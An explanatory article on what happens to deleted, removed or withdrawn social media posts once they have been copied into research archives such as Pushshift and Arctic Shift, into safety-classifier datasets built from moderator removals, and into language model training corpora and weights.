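# Deleted and withdrawn user content in safety datasets and AI model weights

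## What deleting a post does and who can take it down

People can usually delete what they post on websites, but this removes only the website's own copy, and others may already exist. Researchers collect social media posts to study them, and some of these collections become safety datasets. These contain examples labeled as harmful or harmless, which developers use to train or test systems that detect harms such as hate speech or self-harm. Companies also include posts in the much larger bodies of text they use to train language models, the systems behind chatbots. An AI system can therefore continue to draw on a post after its author deletes it.

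People often delete their posts. Reagle (2023), in *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts*, found that users deleted roughly half of their posts on three popular advice subreddits (user-run Reddit communities), which were among the largest on sensitive topics. They deleted most of these within the first day or week. Reagle also interviewed 30 people who had deleted posts. Ten mentioned exposure or keeping the post off their profile, nine had got their answer, and a few had changed their minds or felt attacked. Only about 7% of the people Reagle messaged replied, so the proportions are unreliable. The range of motives is still useful because it suggests how people might feel about a copy in a research file. Someone afraid that a relative will recognize the story may mind a great deal, while someone whose question was answered may not.

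### One comment and its copies

In an invented example, someone with a made-up username posts a comment on a support forum at 21:00 on a Tuesday: "Three weeks without sleep. My sister thinks I stopped drinking and I haven't." The writer deletes it at 11:00 the next morning, after it has been public for fourteen hours.

The forum's operator controls the public page, where a deletion takes effect almost at once. A comment without replies disappears, but one with replies may leave a placeholder. According to an answer in *Deleted post expectations*, a support thread about the Telligent forum software, the program replaces such a comment's text with a "deleted" notice to preserve the structure of the conversation. The page may also contain a copy of the deleted post. Reagle reports that on r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask strangers to judge their conduct, so many authors deleted their posts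 early that the moderators set up a bot to copy each new post into a comment. If the author deletes the post, the bot's copy stays up without the author's name.

The operator also keeps the comment in a database and in backups. *DELF* (Cohn-Gordon, Damaskinos and colleagues, 2020), a paper by Facebook engineers about the company's deletion software, describes a policy under which a deletion should finish within 90 days and the data may then stay in backups for up to 90 more. Google says it aims to remove the item from view immediately, needs around two months to clear it from its storage systems, and may keep the data in encrypted backups for up to six months. So the comment could remain on the operator's machines for half a year after that Wednesday morning.

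The author's deletion eventually reaches those copies if engineers have specified everything the software should delete. One post generates many linked records, such as who reacted to it and whom it tags, and engineers often forget to specify some of them. Between April and July 2019, when the company's tool did not yet require deletion rules, Instagram developers created 70 new kinds of link between records and left out the rules for 56 of them.

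Copies outside the operator's control may have been made within seconds of 21:00. A research archive is a copy of platform content that somebody collects for study and keeps apart from the platform. Pushshift, long a widely used archive of Reddit, collected posts in real time and did not go back for edited versions, according to Archive Team, a volunteer group that saves websites. An archive run this way would still hold the comment as first written after its deletion at 11:00. The commenter would have to find the archive and make a separate removal request, as *Reddit, Pushshift, and deletion* notes was the case with Pushshift. Meta instead gives researchers access inside its own systems, where it wipes their stored data every 30 days so that the data reflects changes in who may see a post, according to its *Data deletion* page. Approved research on systemic risks in the European Union is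 exempt from the wipe.

Next, a research team might take the comment from an archive, label it "at risk", and use it to train a safety classifier, a model that scores text for some harm. During training, the model scores thousands of labeled examples, and software adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring the scores closer to the labels. The team and everyone who has downloaded the dataset hold copies of the comment. They won't know that the author has deleted it unless they check the platform again.

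Some researchers do check who took a comment down. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) describes how researchers copied comments as users posted them, queried Reddit again 24 hours later, and separated the comments that moderators had removed from those that users had deleted themselves. They then recovered the text of the comments removed by moderators, 4,605,947 in total over ten months. This procedure would exclude the invented comment at 21:00 on Wednesday because its author had deleted it. If a moderator had removed it at 11:00 instead, the dataset would have included its full text.

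A training corpus is the body of text or images from which a general model learns. Nobody has to label the text for a language model, because the model learns by predicting the next word, which the corpus already contains. The comment could have entered the corpus through a web crawl during its fourteen public hours, or much later through an archive. In April 2024, Archive Team's Reddit collection became unavailable for download because people were using it to train AI models. The author's deletion does not remove the comment from the corpus, but the developer, who holds the files, could search them for "My sister thinks I stopped drinking" and delete the line. The same search would find a bot's duplicate but not a paraphrase.

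Weights are a different kind of object. They are the numbers a model learns in training, billions of them in a large language model, and they determine its outputs. At each step the software takes some text *x*, measures how badly the model predicts it (the loss, *L*), and shifts the weights *w* a little in the direction that would have lowered the loss:

*w*(new) = *w*(old) − η · ∇*L*(*w*(old), *x*)

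The gradient ∇*L* gives how fast the loss rises as each weight rises, and η is a small number that sets the step size. The comment shifts many weights slightly, and every other text in the corpus shifts the same weights too. No part of the result holds the comment as a record.

Subtracting the shift that a comment caused in a model's weights does not remove all of the comment's effects. Each shift in training depends on the weights at that moment, so the comment also slightly changed the shift from every later text, and those changes remain. An average is simpler, since one person can be removed from the average age of a hundred people by subtracting that person's age from the total and dividing by ninety-nine. The sure remedy is to return to a version of the model from before the comment and train again without it, which is very expensive for a large model.

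Hamburg's data protection authority told users in *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (HmbBfDI, 2025) that training data enters the model irrevocably and that current technology cannot remove its influence. This is roughly right for a finished model, though a developer could still train a new one without the data. It also doesn't mean that anyone can extract a given comment from the model, since models memorize some passages closely enough to repeat them but retain only a faint trace of most others.

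### The kinds of takedown

The writer of the invented comment deleted it, which makes their wish fairly clear. Posts also disappear for reasons unrelated to their authors' wishes, and authors can limit the use of a post without taking it down.

| Act | Who decides | What typically remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Author deletion of one post | The author | Outside copies, replies, quotations |
| Author deletion by closing the account | The author | Nothing, or every post without a name, depending on the site |
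| Moderator removal | A moderator, a bot or the platform | The text, in the moderators' view |
| Account suspension | The platform | Account data that the platform can restore |
| Platform closure | The operator | Whatever outsiders copied in time |
| Hiding one's history | The author | Every post, in the thread where it stands |
| Withdrawal of consent, or objection to a use | The person whose data it is | The post, and any model already trained |

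*Who, Why, and How* (2026) counts about 11.8 million explanations that Reddit moderators attached to removals, 86% of them posted by bots. Bots probably do most of the removing too. The largest category among the bots' explanations is "account issues", with 5.6 million. Only about 131,000 explanations, from bots and people together, cite harmful or illegal content. The figures leave out removals that came without an explanation, but they suggest that a post's removal doesn't mean it was harmful.

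*Honoring user intent*, X's guide for businesses that use its data, distinguishes takedowns partly by who can undo them. A user can permanently delete a post, or delete the account and all its posts, with 30 days to reconsider. A user can also protect the account so that only approved people see its posts. X can suspend an account or withhold a post in a particular country, and only X can lift either measure. A suspension may follow a breach of the rules or a suspected hack. In the case of a hack, the author has done nothing wrong and has not asked for any posts to be removed. X provides large data customers with separate signals for these events and for several of the reversals.

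Without such signals, an outsider sees only that a post is gone. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023) tracked Facebook posts around the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Its researchers could not observe whether Facebook had removed a missing post, the page's owner had deleted it, or the owner had made it private. Missing posts showed a sharp change at 30 hours across many pages, which suggests one common process. A set of 185 voluntarily removed posts had been up for a mean of 7.3 days when last seen, compared with 2.7 days for missing posts overall. From this timing, the researchers concluded that most of the disappearances were due to moderation. That inference is reasonable for the whole set, but it cannot establish why any single post disappeared.

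Hiding one's history is the mildest of these acts. heise online's *Reddit users can now hide posts and comments in their profile* reports that since June 2025 users have been able to keep posts and comments off their public profile, but the posts stay in their communities under the same username. Neowin's *You can now hide your Reddit posts and comments from your profile* adds that the setting applies to whole communities, not individual posts, and that moderators can see a user's full history for up to 28 days after that user posts or comments in their community. Several of Reagle's interviewees had deleted posts because they did not want them listed on their profile. Hiding the posts might have been enough for them, but it would have left the full text available to anyone collecting from the community's page.

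When a platform closes, users have no say in whether their posts come down, and they can no longer delete posts themselves. The same can happen when a platform closes a single community. Reddit banned about 2,000 subreddits on 29 June 2020, most of them inactive. The prospect of closure also prompts copying. Archive Team urges people to back up the communities that Reddit has "quarantined" because, it says, none has come through unscathed.

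Withdrawal differs from all of these because the post can stay up. Meta announced that from 27 May 2025 it would train AI on the public posts of adult European users of Facebook and Instagram. Users can object through a form, without giving reasons. The Irish regulator, the DPC, notes that they can also switch published posts from public to private. HmbBfDI explains that an objection covers only training that takes place after the user files it. LinkedIn's opt-out has the same limit. Fortune (2024) quoted the company as saying that opting out "does not affect training that has already taken place", and Windows Latest's *LinkedIn AI training on personal data* (2025) found the same rule a year later. A person can also delete a post without telling the holder of a copy to stop using it, and the law then determines whether that holder must erase the copy.

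### Where the kinds overlap

If a moderator removes the invented comment at 23:00 and its author deletes it the next day, the deletion can still hide the text from moderators. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2019) studied ChangeMyView, a debating subreddit whose moderators removed 22,788 comments by hand between January 2015 and March 2018. The public saw a notice in place of each comment, but moderators could still see the text in their interface unless the author also deleted it. The Markup's *The Shadows of Removed Posts Are Hiding in Plain Sight on Reddit* (2021) reported that anyone with the direct link could still open a removed post, and that a moderator's comment history worked as an index of what that moderator had removed.

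If a moderator removes a comment and its author then deletes it, a dataset with a single status field will record only one of the two events. A check 24 hours after posting would also miss the author's deletion if it happened later than that. It is safer to count an author's deletion whenever it happens, because the moderator's decision doesn't show what the author wanted.

Quotation is harder to undo. At 22:15 somebody replies, "'My sister thinks I stopped drinking': mine too." The reply belongs to the person who wrote it, so the author of the original comment has no control over it. Platforms have good reason to work this way. Cohn-Gordon and colleagues explain that deleting a group should delete all the posts inside it, whoever wrote them, but deleting a retweet must not delete the original tweet, or malicious users could erase other people's content. A quotation typed into a reply also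 has no link to the original for the software to follow. Archives and datasets then store the sentence under the replier's name and post number, so a cleanup that matches the deleted comment's number will miss it. Private messages raise the same problem. Google tells users that deleting a sent email does not remove the recipients' copies.

Whether closing an account deletes its posts depends on the site. X deletes them, but Reddit leaves them up, so ITPro's *How to delete your Reddit account* treats deleting one's post history as a separate step. However, Reagle noticed that Reddit began to take down some posts 90 days after posting, apparently those of closed accounts, and had not documented the practice. A forum described in Siemens' *Delete your account* lets active members choose between full deletion and a "Deleted user" notice. Yui, a moderator on the WordPress.org support forum, told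 a user that the forum usually does not delete posts but that users can anonymize their accounts.

Where the posts stay up, closing the account removes only the author's name. Some people will have chosen to leave their words for other readers. Others will have assumed that closing the account took everything down, then found that they could no longer log in to delete the posts. "[deleted]" in the author field does not distinguish between these cases. The text still mentions the sister and the drinking, and a relative could recognize the writer from those details.

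In the last case, someone publishes an abusive post about a named woman, who wants it removed although its author does not. She cannot delete it herself, and HmbBfDI points out that an objection she files with Meta does not cover posts about her on other people's accounts. She can ask the account holder to object, or request deletion. Otherwise she depends on moderators to remove the post. US law gives her more leverage over intimate images shared without the subject's consent. The Federal Trade Commission's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains that the Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours to remove such images, and that the commission takes reports about platforms that fail to do so. Even if the platform complies, copies elsewhere survive. Builders of harassment classifiers also look for examples like a removed abusive post, and a dataset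 that filters out only what authors deleted will keep both the post and her name.

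## How research archives keep posts that users deleted

A research archive usually collects each post once, using a program that requests the post from the platform and saves a copy. If the author later deletes the post, the deletion affects only the platform's database, so the archived copy remains. The archive's operator removes the copy only after checking the platform again and finding the post gone, or in response to a deletion notice or a request from the author.

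An archive's copy of a post therefore depends on when the archive retrieved it. If an archive first requested the hypothetical forum comment at noon on Wednesday, an hour after the author deleted it, the archive would have at most a placeholder.

### How Pushshift copied Reddit

In July 2015 Jason Baumgartner of Pushshift published a dataset advertised as containing every public Reddit comment. *Caveat emptor, computational social science* (Gaffney and Matias, 2018) explains how he collected it. Reddit numbers its comments consecutively, and separately does the same for submissions, the posts that open a thread. Baumgartner's program requested items from Reddit by number, a hundred at a time. If an author had deleted an item, Reddit returned a stub, a nearly empty record marking the deletion. Because the program was collecting ten years of old posts, it missed the text of anything deleted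 before it got there.

Live collection keeps much more. *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (Baumgartner, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020) describes a service that copies new posts in real time into two searchable databases and into monthly files that anyone can download. By April 2019 these files held 651,778,198 submissions and 5,601,331,385 comments from 2,888,885 subreddits. Each record has the time of posting and the time of capture, so a reader can work out how long the author had to delete the post before Pushshift copied it. The paper's list of main fields has none for recording a later deletion.

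Pushshift offered full-text search of old Reddit posts and returned up to five times as many results per request as Reddit's own API, the interface programs use to request data. By late 2019, more than 100 peer-reviewed papers had used Pushshift, including some on addiction, eating disorders and mental health. People who post about these subjects may well want to withdraw their posts later.

The copy was never quite complete. Gaffney and Matias looked for breaks in the numbering and for replies to posts that the dataset lacked. Up to February 2016, they counted at most 943,755 missing comments (0.043% of the total) and 1,539,583 missing submissions (0.65%). By June 2017, the counts had reached about 36 million comments and 28 million submissions. Author deletions don't explain these gaps, because a deleted item leaves a stub. Some of the missing items were probably in communities that had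 gone private. Others were public, but Baumgartner's program had failed to collect them. Of 666,542 missing comment numbers, 101,257 belonged to comments that existed.

These gaps are unlikely to have kept any particular deleted post out of the archive, because the monthly loss settled at around 1%. They matter more to researchers. Gaffney and Matias rate the risk as high for studies that follow individual users or map who talks to whom, where one missing post can break a history, but minimal for work that trains machine learning systems on the text of comments. They mention that deletions leave similar gaps in a user's history but do not measure the effect.

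Filling a gap in a dataset can also change which deleted posts it contains. *From Reddit to Wall Street* (2021) reports that Pushshift stopped collecting comments from 25 to 27 January. The paper's researchers filled the gap by requesting the comment threads of 234,881 posts from Reddit. Comments that their authors had deleted by then would have come back without their text, which Pushshift's live collection would probably have captured.

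### How many deleted posts an archive keeps

The share of posts that an archive keeps against their authors' wishes (*K*) is the share that authors eventually delete (*D*) minus the share that they delete before the archive captures them (*C*):

*K* = *D* − *C*

Reagle compared Pushshift's records with the live site, and one of the samples, 1,000 submissions to r/Advice from the spring of 2018, provides both numbers. Pushshift took up to 19 hours to capture the posts, and by then users had deleted 14.8% of them. When Reagle looked up the same posts on Reddit in 2022, users had deleted 51.6%. So *K* = 51.6% − 14.8% = 36.8%, or 368 of the 1,000 posts. Of the posts that users had deleted by 2022, Pushshift had captured about 71% before their deletion.

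A faster archive would have saved more of the posts that users later deleted, up to the full 51.6% if it had copied every post instantly. An archive that started collecting posts in 2022 would have saved none of them.

The figure of 368 is probably a little high. Moderators had removed 9.7% of the sample, including about a dozen posts that users also deleted. Pushshift never had the text of posts that moderators removed before it could capture them. Pushshift may also have erased some posts at users' request.

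But the calculation leaves out people who closed their accounts without deleting their posts. Reddit showed "[deleted]" instead of the author's name on 63.3% of the sampled posts. That is 117 more than the number of posts whose authors had deleted the text. If Pushshift copied those posts while the accounts were open, it still has the usernames, and anyone can use its records to match the posts to the names Reddit removed.

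Reagle repeated the comparison with Reddit for three advice communities, using about 1,000 submissions per community per year. The first figure in each cell is the share that authors deleted, and the second is the share that moderators removed.

| Posts from | r/Advice | r/AmItheAsshole | r/relationship_advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 51.6%, 9.7% | 45.8%, 13.9% | 55.9%, 9.5% |
| 2020 | 53.0%, 12.3% | 48.9%, 47.1% | 58.9%, 9.8% |
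| 2022 | 47.4%, 42.8% | 43.1%, 78.4% | 53.7%, 48.0% |

Author deletion stayed near half throughout, while moderator removal rose steeply. A post can count toward both figures. Reagle had to infer each post's status from fields that Reddit does not document and changes without notice, so the exact percentages may be somewhat off. Author deletion also varied by topic. In 2022 authors had deleted 32.4% of submissions in a group of subreddits about mental health, addiction and similar subjects, and 20.0% in a group about technology.

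To find out when people delete their posts, Reagle followed 5,390 submissions from a single day in July 2022, checking them at least twice a day for 100 days. On r/Advice, users had deleted about 24% within the first day or so, 29% by the fourth day and 44% by the hundredth. An archive that copied these posts only on the fourth day would have kept about 15% of them against their authors' wishes. By day 40, users in each community were deleting only a few of the submissions a day.

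Reagle suggests that researchers who want to avoid collecting posts that users later delete should keep this time frame in mind, which in practice means waiting about a month before collecting. Waiting would help a good deal, but some people delete posts much later. One interviewee cleared out old posts "every few years or so", and a copy made after a month would still contain them.

### Asking an archive to remove a post

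Reagle reports that Pushshift's backlog of removal requests was at one point more than a year long. Meanwhile, several websites used Pushshift's data to show people what had disappeared from Reddit. Readers could see this material on one of them, Unddit, by changing two letters in a thread's web address. Another, Reveddit, restored posts that moderators had removed but not those that users had deleted themselves, so the operator of a service built on an archive can choose to treat the two differently.

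Data that Pushshift removed stayed in older copies of its files. A service called Archivesort ran on such copies for a short time. Researchers have also used versions of the Reddit data packaged for other tools, such as Google's BigQuery and Cornell University's ConvoKit.

Of the people Reagle interviewed, 16 said they were not concerned that archives and services keep copies of deleted posts, 4 were mildly concerned, 3 were moderately concerned, and none expressed strong concern. Of those who addressed whether they had known about these archives and services, 11 had not and 6 had. Interviewees mainly minded that someone might identify them. One who used throwaway accounts for such posts felt there was "no way to tie it back to me". Another thought only a serious stalker would search an archive, and disliked the moderators' bot more because its copy sits in the comments under the original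 post.

The response rate was low, below 2% among throwaway accounts, so these answers are weak evidence about people who delete posts in general. Someone who had deleted a post out of fear might well ignore a stranger's message about it. The respondents' lack of worry also depended on the copy not being linked to their other activity. The bot on r/AmItheAsshole leaves out the username, but Pushshift records include it with the text. Anyone who knows the username can find that person's other posts in the archive, including those they deleted to keep them off their profile.

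### After Reddit cut off Pushshift

According to Archive Team, Reddit announced new restrictions on its API and a paid tier on 18 April 2023, then banned Pushshift on 1 May. Pushshift stopped collecting at about 17:02 GMT that day, and its archives of earlier data went offline a week later. *Reddit, Pushshift, and deletion* says one purported reason for the ban was that Pushshift kept deleted posts, made users opt out separately and acted slowly on their requests. Reddit also had a commercial interest, as it planned to charge some third-party apps for access. Morris (2023), in *Your favorite subreddit is probably dark*, reported that moderators had closed nearly 7,200 subreddits in protest at that plan by the morning of 12 June.

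The ban stopped Pushshift from collecting new posts, but by then other people had its old files. A torrent with submissions and comments from June 2005 to December 2022 remained on Academic Torrents, a nonprofit service for sharing research data. People who download a torrent can share the files with others, so neither Reddit nor Pushshift can recall them.

Researchers still use these files. *Quantifying correlations between information overload and fake news during COVID-19 pandemic* (2026) draws on a Pushshift collection that first covered the 20,000 largest subreddits and has since grown to 40,000. Its data include 93,576 posts from r/COVID19positive, whose name suggests that many posters were writing about their own infections. *The Emergence of Causal Curiosity from Prior Causal Belief Networks* (September 2026) uses Reddit data distributed through Academic Torrents and notes that the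 dataset specifies no license. A post that someone wrote in 2018 and deleted in 2019 can therefore appear in a 2026 study.

Pushshift still exists, but only moderators approved by Reddit can use it. According to Pushshift's guide, returning users will have the full dataset they had before. Xpoz, a company that sells searches of Reddit data, updated its guide *How to Get Historical Reddit Data After Pushshift (2026)* (2026) in October 2026. The guide still describes Pushshift as restricted to moderators and lists Arctic Shift and Academic Torrents among the current alternatives.

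Arctic Shift is open to anyone and offers downloadable files, an API and a search page. It has kept adding new posts, and GitPedia's *Arctic shift* lists a release for May 2026 that came out on 11 June. Others copy the archive. The *Arctic Shift Reddit Archive* on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, is a partly finished conversion of 3.6 terabytes of compressed files, covering December 2005 to February 2026. Its page lists training language models among the recommended uses.

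Arctic Shift's data arrive with a 36-hour delay so that scores and comment counts are accurate, according to Context7's *Arctic Shift*, a machine-written summary of the project's documentation. If Arctic Shift reads each post only after 36 hours, it would miss the text of the invented comment, which its author deleted after 14 hours, but it may have the text if it also takes an earlier copy. It evidently has the text of some posts that are no longer on Reddit, because the browser extension Reddit Uncensored fetches missing usernames, titles and text from it whenever a user opens a thread with deleted content.

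People can search Arctic Shift for their username to check whether it has their data, and can ask it to remove that data. Its page also links to separate removal forms for two other archives, Pushshift and PullPush. Someone who has deleted a post on Reddit may therefore have to make three more requests, and must remember the username they posted under, which may have been a throwaway. Even then, the post stays in files that other people have already downloaded.

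Reddit has continued to restrict copying of its content. Until recently, anyone could add ".json" to a Reddit address and get the page as structured data without an account. *Why Reddit blocked unauthenticated JSON in 2026* reports that Reddit announced on 28 May 2026 that it was ending this access, leaving the official API and other authenticated or managed routes. The change also makes it harder for researchers with an old copy to check which of its posts users have since deleted.

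### Lists of identifiers instead of text

Researchers long shared data from Twitter, now X, in a form that automatically leaves out deleted tweets. Twitter's rules allowed them to share up to 50,000 full tweets per user per day, and only by non-automated means. For larger datasets, they could share only tweet or user IDs. Recipients then have to fetch the tweets from Twitter again and can't retrieve any that their authors have deleted, so datasets shared this way, including hate-speech datasets, lose posts.

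When researchers share a dataset as a list of tweet ID numbers, recipients cannot retrieve deleted tweets from Twitter, but the original collector still has the text. Zubiaga (2017), in *A Longitudinal Assessment of the Persistence of Twitter Datasets*, used such retained collections to measure how many tweets disappear. Between February 2012 and May 2016, Zubiaga collected 147,055,035 tweets about 30 events, from the Super Bowl to the Paris attacks, as the events happened. In May 2016 Zubiaga tried to fetch them all again by ID number, as a new user of the datasets would, and retrieved 119,752,714, or 81.4%. The original files therefore contained about 27 million tweets that Twitter no longer supplied.

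Older collections had lost more, with up to 30% of tweets gone after four years. But Zubiaga cites an earlier dataset, released for a 2011 research competition, that lost 27.3% of its tweets within six months. In later competitions, participants typically failed to retrieve around 10% to 15% of the tweets.

Some of these tweets disappeared for reasons other than users deleting them. Researchers had begun to study user deletion separately by 2013, when Almuhimedi and colleagues published *Tweets are forever*, a large-scale analysis of deleted tweets. According to Zubiaga, they examined which kinds of tweets people delete, by posting software, sentiment and day of the week. Others tried to predict which tweets people would delete, mostly with poor results. Deleted tweets made up about 3% of the data in some of that work and 23% in another study, so the rate depends heavily on which tweets researchers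 collect and how long they wait to check for deletions.

Zubiaga then tested whether the surviving tweets still represented the originals. Word counts in the two versions did not differ significantly in any of the four periods (the p-values ran from 0.638 to 0.904, and a value below 0.05 would have been significant). The surviving text also had almost the same mix of words as random samples of the same size from the originals. The follower counts, the retweet counts and the set of authors did differ significantly, though some of that is unrelated to deletion, since follower counts change for everyone.

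The result for text is reassuring for someone studying what most people said about the Super Bowl, but less so for someone studying a small group. Word counts across millions of tweets mostly reflect the majority, so they could stay about the same even if nearly all of the small group's tweets disappeared.

### What researchers miss when they study only surviving posts

Elmas (2023), in *The Impact of Data Persistence Bias on Social Media Studies*, looked for such losses using original tweets from the Internet Archive's public Twitter collection. The collection is a 1% sample that Twitter supplied as people posted. It runs from 2011 to 2021 and still contains tweets that later disappeared. Anyone could therefore get the full text of deleted tweets in the sample, even while many researchers were sharing only tweet ID numbers.

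Elmas fetched the tweets again in October 2021. In a random sample of 3.48 million tweets from 2020, 61% were still available. The rate was 70% for tweets about the iPhone but only 15% for tweets about QAnon, a conspiracy theory whose promoters Twitter had suspended in large numbers. The missing tweets on conspiracy theories mostly supported them, while the remaining tweets often contained the words "conspiracy theory" and seem to have come mainly from critics. Someone who rebuilt the QAnon dataset from its tweet ID numbers would therefore be studying a rather different group of people from those in the original.

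The losses also changed the political balance. Elmas estimated each user's leaning from the accounts they followed, on a scale where positive scores indicate the Republican side. Removing the missing tweets moved the random sample's average from 0.15 to −0.23. Elmas had scores for only 15% of the tweets in that sample, so the size of the shift is uncertain for Twitter as a whole, but almost all of the topic datasets also shifted left.

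Elmas then tested the effect on an existing study that had classified 2.6 million tweets about immigration by how they presented the issue. Of these, 56.9% were still available. The share was 45.6% for tweets that presented immigrants as threats and 65.5% for those that presented them as victims. Tweets about immigrants as a threat to public order were more common than tweets about immigrants as victims in the original dataset, but less common among the tweets that remained. Most other rankings held, and threats of all kinds combined were still the most common theme, so researchers using a rebuilt dataset would have reached wrong conclusions on some questions but not others.

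Of the missing tweets for which Elmas could establish the reason, 54% came from suspended accounts, 34% were deleted by their authors, and 10% came from accounts that had been made private, sometimes only temporarily. An ID-only dataset drops all of these tweets. Dropping them respects the wishes of people who deleted a tweet or protected their account, but it also removes everything from suspended users, who may have wanted their tweets to stay up.

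Elmas recommends collecting data in real time and sharing it in full, which would prevent the bias but also preserve every deleted tweet. Researchers could instead keep tweets from suspended accounts and drop those that users had deleted themselves. They could have told the two apart from 2021, when Twitter began offering a service that reported why a tweet was unavailable. But they would still have lost some of the accounts they most wanted to study. Bastos describes influence campaigns whose accounts disappear in the following months, some suspended by the platform and others deleted by the people running them, reportedly to cover their tracks. Twitter's service would not have distinguished these deletions from one by someone who regretted a tweet about their family.

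## Deleted and removed posts as training data for safety classifiers

Safety datasets contain a lot of content that users or platforms have taken down. Some researchers collect posts that moderators removed and use the removal as the label for harmful content. Others collect public posts and have people label them. Many of these posts later disappear because platforms suspend accounts that post abuse or users delete posts they regret.

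Moderators' removals are an inexpensive source of labels for safety classifiers. Evans, Moniz and Coheur (2024) point out in *A Study on Bias Detection and Classification in Natural Language Processing* that reading abuse for a living is distressing, and moderators have already done that work in communities whose rules they know. But a removal shows only that a moderator wanted the comment gone. Moderators also remove promotional links, criticism of moderators and comments that only say thanks, so a model trained on their decisions learns a community's moderation habits as well as what it considers harmful.

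### Training on removed Reddit comments

Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018), in *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, trained 100 classifiers on Reddit comments that moderators had removed. They identified these comments with a 24-hour check, which relied on Reddit replacing a comment's text with "removed" if a moderator had taken it down and with "deleted" if the author had.

Before training, the researchers filtered the 4.6 million removed comments. They dropped 101,502 written by Reddit's moderation bot and 1,051,623 replies to removed comments, because moderators often remove a comment's replies along with it, even if the replies broke no rule. They then kept only the 100 English-language subreddits with at least 5,000 removed comments, which left 2,831,664 comments.

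For each subreddit, they paired the removed comments with an equal number that moderators had left up, and trained a classifier to tell the two apart. They used fastText, a simple text-classification program. It gives each word, and each run of two or three words, a list of 200 numbers, and represents a comment by the average of these lists, *h*. It also learns one list for "removed" and one for "kept". If *d* is the difference between those two, the program estimates the chance of removal as

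*P*(removed) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*·*h*))

where *d*·*h* means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. Training adjusts all the lists until *P* is as close as possible to 1 for removed comments and to 0 for the others. A phrase that appears mostly in removed comments will then raise the score of any new comment that contains it. So a removed comment affects how the classifier treats other people's comments, whether or not anyone could recover its text from the model.

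The classifiers' average F1 score was 71.4%. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged comments that moderators had really removed) with recall (the share of removed comments that the classifier flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This is a modest result. If F1 is calculated for the removed comments alone, a program that flagged everything would score 67% on such an evenly split test. Part of the difficulty is the labels. Moderators don't see every comment, so some "kept" examples probably broke the rules too.

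Chandrasekharan and colleagues then had every classifier score the removed comments from all 100 communities, to look for comments that nearly every community would remove. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (Chandrasekharan and Gilbert, 2019), which released the data, lists eight kinds of comment that at least 85 of the classifiers would remove. They include racist and homophobic hate speech, misogynistic slurs and personal attacks, but also criticism of moderators and views on Donald Trump that went against the community's own.

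The release contains the text of more than two million removed comments, with over 40,000 sorted by type of violation. Three people identified each type by reading ten comments from it, and software then picked the roughly 5,000 comments that fitted it best. Nearly all the comments labelled "hate speech" therefore got that label without anyone reading them to classify them. People whose comments the software misfiled have little chance of finding out.

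Chandrasekharan and Gilbert decided against using comments that users had deleted, because these "felt qualitatively different to everyone with whom we discussed this research". That rule is easy to apply to the removed comments, but it is harder to be sure that the harmless ones follow it. The 2018 paper defines harmless comments as all those in the researchers' logs that no moderator had removed within 24 hours. Taken literally, this includes comments that users had deleted by then, unless the researchers filtered them out, as well as any that users deleted later. The invented comment about three weeks without sleep, which no moderator objected to, could have been included in such a dataset as an example of acceptable speech.

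The researchers also say they did not link the released comments to their authors or subreddits. This protects people from casual exposure, but it makes withdrawal harder. Commenters would have to recognize their own comments by the wording, and someone holding a copy can't easily check whether the commenter has since deleted the comment from Reddit.

### How far one removed comment travels

*Crossmod* presents a tool that combines many classifiers trained on past moderator decisions and recommends removals to human moderators. In a simulation using live conversations from two subreddits with over ten million subscribers each, the tool was 86% accurate at detecting comments that moderators would remove. Four moderators said they would have removed 95.3% of the comments it flagged, though four people is a small sample.

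In *MoMoE*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2025) still use comments that moderators removed in 2016 and 2017. They took 10,000 comments, some removed and some not, from each of seven subreddits, and adapted small open language models to each community's decisions. For a new comment, their system picks the most relevant of these models and combines their predictions. On 30 subreddits not used in training, the best version achieved an F1 of 0.72. A comment removed from r/politics in 2016 can therefore influence moderation decisions in other communities.

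Each reuse also creates new copies. Goyal and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which rule each removed comment had broken, so the text passed through another company's systems. Their dataset includes each comment's subreddit and the comment it replied to. Somebody else wrote that parent comment and may have deleted it, but the removal label on the reply doesn't show whether they did. Chandrasekharan was one of the researchers, so the team may have had access to more than the public files.

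### NormVio and the archive behind it

For *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations* (2021), Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues used moderators' comments to identify which rule each removed comment had broken. They collected the 500 most recent comments from every moderator of the 100,000 most popular subreddits, and kept those that replied to a removed comment and cited a rule by number or quoted it. Reddit no longer showed the removed comments, so they searched for the text in Pushshift, a large Reddit archive.

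The researchers recovered 20,137 removed comments from the archive, about half the total, and failed to recover another 20,727. They matched the recovered comments with 31,875 that moderators had left up in the same threads. The resulting dataset, NormVio, covers 3,234 subreddits. The researchers then used the language model BERT to train nine classifiers, one for each type of violation. Their best version scored an F1 of 78.64%, averaged across types.

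The dataset is good evidence for training classifiers on real removals. Only 55% of the removed comments broke rules on incivility or hate speech. Perspective, a widely used toxicity scorer, missed 42% of all violations, and a model the researchers trained only on uncivil and hateful comments missed 34%. Adding a comment's subreddit to the classifier's input helped more than adding the preceding conversation, and a general collection of insults could not have supplied the subreddit.

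Park and colleagues also considered withdrawal. They released only comment IDs and expected users of the dataset to fetch the text from Pushshift. If someone asked Pushshift to erase a comment, anyone who fetched the dataset afterwards would not receive its text. Park and colleagues included instructions for requesting erasure.

This arrangement works only while people fetch the text from Pushshift itself. Pushshift is now closed to most researchers, who may instead look up NormVio's IDs in an older copy of Pushshift's files and get comments that Pushshift has since erased. Erasing a comment also doesn't change classifiers already trained on it.

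### Leaving the well-known datasets

Two of the standard collections of toxic comments come from sites where authors had little control over their comments. One uses Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Wikipedia keeps old versions of its pages, so a comment stays readable in the page history after its author removes it, unless an administrator hides that version. The other comes from Civil Comments, which ran comment sections for news sites. When it closed at the end of 2017, it released about two million public comments as a permanent open archive, and commenters lost the site where they might have deleted theirs.

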